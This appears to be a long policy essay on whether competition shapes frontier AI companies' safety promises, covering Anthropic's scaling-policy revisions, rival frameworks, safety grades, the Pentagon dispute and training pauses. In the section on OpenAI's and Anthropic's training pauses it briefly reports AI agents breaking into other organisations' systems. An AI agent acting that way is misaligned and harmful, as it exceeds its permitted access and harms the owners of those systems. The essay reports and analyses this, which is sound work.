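Ambiguous test results are a scientific problem that a monopoly would also have. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Rapid releases therefore make the ambiguity worse, and competition is one cause of rapid releases.

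Money can also affect how a company reads an unclear result. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could require expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. Anthropic says it added the safeguards when in doubt, as it did with level 3.

The threshold for AI research is a good test of this incentive. Once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to make a formal case that the risks were acceptable. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the requirement.

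The remaining threshold is much higher. It requires AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that the company based this statement on the progress it expected, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they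 posed little risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic therefore declared that it had reached a threshold only after the policy had made doing so much less burdensome, as the incentive argument predicts. Its AI had also improved in the meantime, so the declaration doesn't prove that the burden had held it back. The declaration is also unlikely to trigger either of the promises to delay. OpenAI is pursuing automated research too, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival is close. It would also struggle to show that every rival has contained the risk, since Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment.

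Politics is not a market incentive, although companies influence it through lobbying. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to impose binding rules on the whole industry, but found that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

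Some safeguards are more than a single company can provide. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company without rivals couldn't provide it either, but it could wait until somebody worked out how. Without such safeguards, Anthropic's old policy might have required a long pause, which the company was unwilling to accept because of competition.

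Anthropic argues on safety grounds that if it paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that cared only about revenue would also refuse to pause in that situation, so we can't tell from the decision which motive mattered more. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless rivals rather than responding to one that had already overtaken it.

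### The race to the top

Anthropic had hoped competition would strengthen safety promises, as rivals copied the practices that helped it recruit. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

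The original policy's level 3 requirements led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic began using them in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. Some other companies now have similar filters.

Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. OpenAI's first framework had its own stopping rule, which barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and several governments now require frameworks by law.

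Anthropic can't take all the credit for this. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and in Seoul the following May, many companies promised governments that they would write safety frameworks. The practices that spread were also fairly easy to adopt, since rivals could copy a document or a filter without giving up their place at the frontier. The record therefore doesn't show that a race to the top can spread a practice that would hurt a company's competitive position as much as a long pause would.

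Amodei wants Anthropic to be at the frontier so that it can raise standards, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safeguards. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, partly because Amodei also accepts that a company can raise standards without being first. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

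### Exceptions for careless rivals

Other companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own use of them might depend on whether others did. Meta's framework from the same month applied its strictest limits to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, those limits might no longer apply to Meta's model.

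OpenAI added the most detailed exception in April 2025, saying it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

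These exceptions rely on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the first unguarded model raises the annual chance of a catastrophic attack by 4 percentage points, and each later one adds only half a point because attackers already have the first. Four such models add 5.5 points in total. If one company then restores its safeguards, the risk falls by only half a point, whereas the whole increase disappears if all four do.

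Each of the four companies could truthfully say that its own safeguards make little difference, even though their combined safeguards make a large one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would not necessarily stop it from reasoning this way, since it might decide that half a point is not a meaningful increase. And if every company only has to be slightly safer than the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

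Williams and Freund also object that a company that wants to use such an exception has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. They think Anthropic did better to drop its pause commitment openly than to keep it and rely on the exception later.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies have also made governments promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. Sixteen companies eventually signed voluntary commitments to the White House, seven of them in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score how well each company had kept eight of these commitments, based on its public disclosures.

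OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A company with excellent security may disclose little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then get no credit. OpenAI also got the top score despite facing as much competition as anyone, which doesn't fit a simple account in which competition weakens promises.

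In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was close to a shared version of Anthropic's pause commitment, but nobody had the power to enforce it. Anthropic's policy no longer contains an unconditional promise of that kind.

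The companies' record since then is mixed. Twelve had frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI published a draft on time, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a first, brief account of the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

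*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company specified a capability level at which it would pause development. The grades measure the quality of the written promises, not whether companies kept them, and they predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

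### Competition or better evidence?

Anthropic always described its policy as a living document. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since a promise can mislead people even if a footnote allows exceptions.

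Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on what rivals do, and competition, or the expectation of it, explains that change better than new evidence does. Anthropic had not discovered that dangerous models were safer than it thought, and it had become less able to show that the biological risk was low. Better evidence does explain some other revisions. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

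So far, though, Anthropic has given up promises about future models and kept the main protections it already had. Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first, but came to see it more favorably because of this and the new Risk Reports. They still worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

Anthropic has also taken some steps that its rivals had not matched. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about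 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have minded a delay of this size.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a decisive level of capability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the delay would total only 12 weeks.

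Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has accepted on its own. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment, so part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new rule. The rest roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

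## Why do companies in the same market behave differently?

Frontier AI companies in the same market often behave differently, so competition alone doesn't dictate what they do. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same broad rights to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI. Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed. Anthropic also held back a model because it was too good at finding security flaws, a few months after xAI had let its chatbot undress strangers in photographs.

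Explaining all of this by market incentives requires showing either that the differences between the companies are small where it matters or that the companies occupy different places in the market. If the explanation is instead that some leaders have stronger convictions, it needs evidence that their restraint cost their companies money, because leaders without those convictions would also show restraint if it were profitable.

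### How far apart the companies are

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
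|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| **Meta** | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
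| **xAI** | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it lets outsiders test them. The current harms category includes safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers. Information sharing, the closest category to a transparency score, includes whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and whether it reports serious incidents to governments.

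Anthropic and xAI are both American companies competing to build the most capable models, yet reviewers placed them two full grades apart. That is hard to explain if the market leaves companies no room for choice. But the grades vary least on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The companies seem to differ more over precautions that do little to weaken their competitive position. Publishing a chatbot's instructions gives little away to competitors, whereas stopping work could lose a company its place at the frontier.

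The grades are rough. The experts chose their own weights and relied mainly on public evidence, so they couldn't always tell whether a company did little or just disclosed little. They also had to assume that official reports were true. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders more evidence to credit and is one of the indicators. xAI, which had always responded before, didn't respond this time and fell from a D to an F.

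How companies compare also depends on the measure. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well companies had kept their promises to the White House, and OpenAI came first, ahead of Anthropic.

The gap at the top has narrowed a little since the first index in 2024. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, Anthropic got a C that year and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are now one grade step behind Anthropic instead of at least two. The gap between top and bottom hasn't closed. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in winter 2025, only Meta has improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have slipped. OpenAI's slip may be trivial, since it missed another C+ by 0.02 points. The indicators have also changed over the years, so small changes in grade don't mean much.

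### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

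Anthropic faced larger penalties than losing the work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to contractors from hostile countries (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). Hegseth also said that defense contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law gave him no such power.

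The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Two days later, the department ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI signed an agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and 9to5Mac notes that OpenAI claimed to have won the safeguards Anthropic had failed to get. If so, the two companies disagreed less about surveillance and weapons than about which contract wording to trust. But OpenAI added explicit limits on domestic surveillance after its staff and customers objected, so the first version apparently left some doubt. The Pentagon also cleared xAI for classified systems. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military with frontier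 AI, and perhaps some of the terms, but didn't stop the military from getting it.

Anthropic sued under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing a critic. She found the measures "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

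In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore go on removing Claude and keeping it out of defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought in late November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

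Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right and the ruling stands, companies will have a stronger reason to agree to the Pentagon's requests, and they may behave more alike.

### What the refusal cost

*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values the deal that went to OpenAI at up to $200 million. That is at most about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which had been about $14 billion a few weeks earlier.

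Hegseth's wider threat was far more serious because Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also work for the Pentagon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat had a 5% chance of destroying half of Anthropic's business. The expected loss would have been $350 million a year, more than the whole contract. Anthropic could still have backed down after Hegseth made the threat, but it announced that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

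Lightsource carried a report in early March that defense contractors were dropping Claude. But Claude also gained users because many people disliked OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense, and it became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American App Store that weekend. The number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% in a day and its downloads fell 13%, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

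The 295% figure doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost, because few people uninstall an app on a normal day. Claude had also been climbing before the dispute came to a head. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the app ranked 42nd on February 8 and had been in the top ten almost every day since. ChatGPT was still ahead on Android phones.

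Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May, Fortune (2026) reported, and $65 billion a few months later, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. App users can't account for most of that growth, since businesses provide at least 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The refusal may still have cost Anthropic revenue, because the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned of possible "material revenue losses", and Nolan adds that customers might demand extra contractual protection. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't measure the dispute's effect on revenue.

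Anthropic probably took a large risk and then suffered little harm. The risk matters more than the outcome for judging its motives, since nobody in February could count on a boycott of ChatGPT or a favorable judge. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. It recruits people who care about such limits, and customers abroad may not want a supplier that helps American agencies with surveillance.

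Anthropic might also have had less to gain from accepting the government's terms than it appeared, if it expected the government to stay hostile anyway. Steven Feldstein, who studies the military use of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". The White House's top AI adviser had already accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

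### Conviction or corporate form?

The dispute gives reason to doubt that legal structures will protect a company's mission. *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt's legal analysis of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, calls OpenAI's arrangements for protecting its mission the most elaborate among frontier AI companies, yet finds that the company "did not visibly resist" the government. Anthropic, which had a thinner structure and a leader willing to risk the business, did resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

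If so, the structural explanation is wrong about this decision, because another leader in Amodei's place might have signed. But the comparison rests on only two companies and one event, and OpenAI may have bargained in private. OpenAI had also seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing before it signed. Anthropic's corporate form may also have left Amodei free to take the risk by protecting him from dismissal.

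The refusal was also narrower than the publicity suggested. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Fortune reported in March that the military was using Claude in its war with Iran to help process intelligence and targeting data. When journalists asked Amodei whether Claude was used in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He also said the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

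Anthropic followed the rest of the industry into military work but refused two uses that OpenAI says it also ruled out. Conviction may explain why Anthropic refused them and kept refusing when threatened. A motive the companies share, whether money or a belief in arming democracies, probably explains why all four changed their minds about military work within two years.

### A model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the general public. The model could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic limited access to selected organizations, which could use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals found them. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards, to the public.

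Anthropic has not published what the delay cost. Its annualized revenue averaged roughly $40 billion that spring, or about $6.7 billion over two months. If selling Mythos generally would have added 10% to that (an invented figure), Anthropic gave up around $670 million in sales. That is several times the Pentagon contract, although some customers probably waited and bought later.

A purely commercial company might also have restricted access to Mythos. Criminals could have used the model to attack Anthropic's own customers, and lawsuits would have followed. Large models are also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power loses less by limiting access. Describing a model as too powerful to sell is also very good advertising. The restricted version still had important users. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic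 had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

Events in June showed another commercial risk of releasing such models. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the government lifted the order. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way. After June, any frontier company had a selfish reason to be careful with models that are good at hacking. Anthropic had held Mythos back two months earlier, so its decision is somewhat better evidence of conviction than similar decisions since.

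### A training run on hold

That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and earning rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date. Forlini (2026) also reported the pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and Forkast, a trade publication, called it the first time a frontier lab had stopped its largest training effort over safety.

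The company gave two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It used the time to seal off its research systems from the internet and to monitor more of what its models did in training. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

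In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that waits a month while the others continue loses about 2.5% of its value because its odds of winning the race fall. Two weeks would therefore cost a little over 1%, or more than $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. This is a rough estimate, since the model's assumptions are not measurements of the real market. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI paused only part of its work and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. But the cost could be much higher if the largest run stayed on hold for months.

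OpenAI had plenty of commercial reasons to pause. Businesses won't want to buy agents that break into other companies' computers, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or an order like the one Anthropic received in June. Insecure research systems also put OpenAI's own secrets at risk. A sensible company in that position would almost certainly not have carried on as before, whatever its leaders thought about extinction.

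Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading lab to reveal that it had temporarily paused some training over fears of rogue agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Claude had been involved in break-ins too. Mowshowitz lists several complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that these incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration".

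Two companies with different founders, governing bodies and customers therefore did much the same thing within weeks of each other. The structural explanation predicts such similarity when both face the same shock. But the pauses contradict its crudest version, in which no company can ever pause. Both companies learned that their agents were more dangerous than they had assumed, and such evidence can slow a company down even when its rivals and investors stay the same.

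### Care as a market position

Defenders of the structural explanation can reasonably reply to the scorecards that these companies don't really face the same market. InterCapital, an investment site, estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, roughly the reverse of OpenAI's mix. PitchBook (2026) puts the share at 80% and counts more than 1,000 customers that each pay over $1 million a year. Businesses tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers, so we would expect a supplier that depends on them to spend more on reliability and documentation. On this view, Anthropic is careful because its customers will pay for care, as some carmakers' customers pay for safety, and a new chief executive would continue the practice.

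This fits Anthropic's high marks for information sharing and the biology filters that few of its customers would ever notice. It fits Mistral poorly, because the French company also sells mainly to businesses but came last of the nine companies.

Market position also predicts the wrong outcome in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a label that could drive away every defense contractor should have made it give in sooner than a company that relies on consumer subscriptions. Yet it refused, and the people who rewarded it were mostly consumers, who provide a small part of its revenue. Business customers may also respect a supplier that sticks to its terms, but if the theory would have explained a surrender just as well, the refusal is no evidence for it.

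A company's market position also depends partly on its leaders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful, and a company with a reputation for care will attract cautious customers. The founders' beliefs therefore helped create a market position that may now keep the company careful, even under a new leader.

Another reply is that the companies will become more alike as the stakes rise. None of these decisions came close to making a company lose its place at the frontier, except possibly the Pentagon dispute, and the worst outcome there never happened. The contract was worth about 1% of a year's sales, the Mythos delay lasted about two months, and OpenAI's main training pause lasted two weeks. Leaders can follow their convictions when the losses are that small. The weakened pledges to pause suggest that they expect to have less freedom when they stand to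 lose more.

Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that the stock market will speed this up. If OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first, analysts may decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe, even if the company believes it made the right decision. That has not happened so far, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its 14-day wait in November. But the company was growing very fast at the time, and two weeks is unlikely to let a rival get far ahead.

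## What do the companies' calls for regulation show about their motives?

In 2026 the heads of several frontier companies asked governments to regulate them and to help slow the whole industry down. Some critics called the requests advertising, and others called them an attempt to shut out competitors. Defenders replied that the company heads are frightened. The requests alone can't settle the argument, but we can compare them with what the same companies did when lawmakers wrote bills.

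### What they asked for

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety tests and report accidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei asked for regulation closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside evaluators would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favoritism.

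In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also asked for slower progress. He proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would then try to bring in authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could take that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated.

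*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Most of this support amounted to a few sentences on social media, although OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

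### Four readings

| Reading | What the companies would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity:** warnings make the product look powerful | Warn most loudly when they have something to sell, and stay vague about rules | Warnings that hurt sales or share prices |
| **Regulatory capture:** rules will hold back competitors | Ask for rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't | Exemptions for smaller rivals, or rules that fall hardest on the leader |
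| **Sincere fear:** the leaders believe what they say | Give the same warnings whether or not it pays, and push for strict rules | Lobbying against strict rules that would bind everyone |
| **Common rule:** the firm would slow down if its rivals had to | Ask for limits on every serious competitor, and slow down only a little alone | Lobbying against limits that would bind its rivals equally |

Fear of AI and the wish for a rule that binds every company predict nearly the same behavior, and a company can have both. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of rival companies expressed both. They warned that AI could outrun human control and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But in some models of AI races, even a purely selfish firm without this fear would want a limit on everyone.

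### Is it advertising?

The argument that these calls are publicity is based mainly on their timing. Anthropic was about to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction also distracts from present harms such as the use of AI in war.

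But global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, as investors considered what a slowdown in AI development would do to economic growth, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). In an interview released on the day of the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons to wait, but a company using fear to sell shares would have gone ahead with the sale.

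The June essay doesn't look like a distraction either, since most of it is about subjects other than catastrophe. In it, Amodei proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, limits on the government's use of purchased personal data, and possible taxes on AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. A desire for publicity may have affected when and how the companies gave their warnings, but it doesn't explain the detailed proposals well.

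### The case for capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, says Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He predicts long queues of models waiting for approval, as at an American driver's license office (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The left-wing writer Cory Doctorow has long argued more generally that when an industry shrinks to a handful of firms, they can capture their regulators, because they can easily agree on what to ask of the government and have the profits to pay for lobbying.

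The investor Gavin Baker makes a subtler case that doesn't require anyone to be lying. Olson reports that Baker said Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

Safety rules can favor large firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Audits that cost a hypothetical $30 million a year would take less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but 30% of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. According to Kahn's summary, Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to favor rules that exempt smaller companies or less capable models. California's 2025 law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

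The startup would then pay nothing, while a challenger with revenue of $600 million would pay 5%. That would be a real burden just as the challenger starts to threaten the leaders. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford audits. The cost of computing power probably keeps out far more competitors than rules like these would.

A more serious worry is that regulation could shut out open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their models would therefore ban open-weight releases at the frontier, even if nobody intended that. Olson notes that many American companies use cheap open models from China, partly to protect themselves from the frontier companies, and might lose access to them under a slowdown. Amodei says he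 wants to leave room for open models while addressing their risks, and the effect on competition would depend on how he did both.

Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley also argue that a slowdown would freeze the leaders' advantage. Whether it would depends on which companies the slowdown covers. If the leader is six months ahead of a follower and both halve their speed, the follower never catches up, and the same gap now takes a year to cross. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower draws level in a year. A rule that exempts less capable models mainly slows the leader until the follower gets close to the frontier, and then tends to slow both.

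Karpf, who wants the industry regulated, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. But a wish to protect a lead can't explain why Musk, whose company was behind, agreed with Amodei. The accusers have interests too, since Sacks and Baker, as technology investors, would profit from an industry with few rules.

### Did the fear come before the companies?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the explanations based on publicity and regulatory capture are "clearly false". He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio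 now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried.

Alexander also shows that the warnings are old. In 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

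Finally, Alexander says that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", and the backlash gives his view some support. Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and made it harder to build data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the public mood by trying to outlaw the most advanced systems.

This is strong evidence that the leaders didn't invent the danger to sell a product or win a favorable law. It is much weaker evidence that the laws they ask for are good ones. Bengio agrees that AI could be catastrophic, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's preferred rules are the right ones, and a person can sincerely hold a belief for 13 years and still apply it in ways that happen to suit his company.

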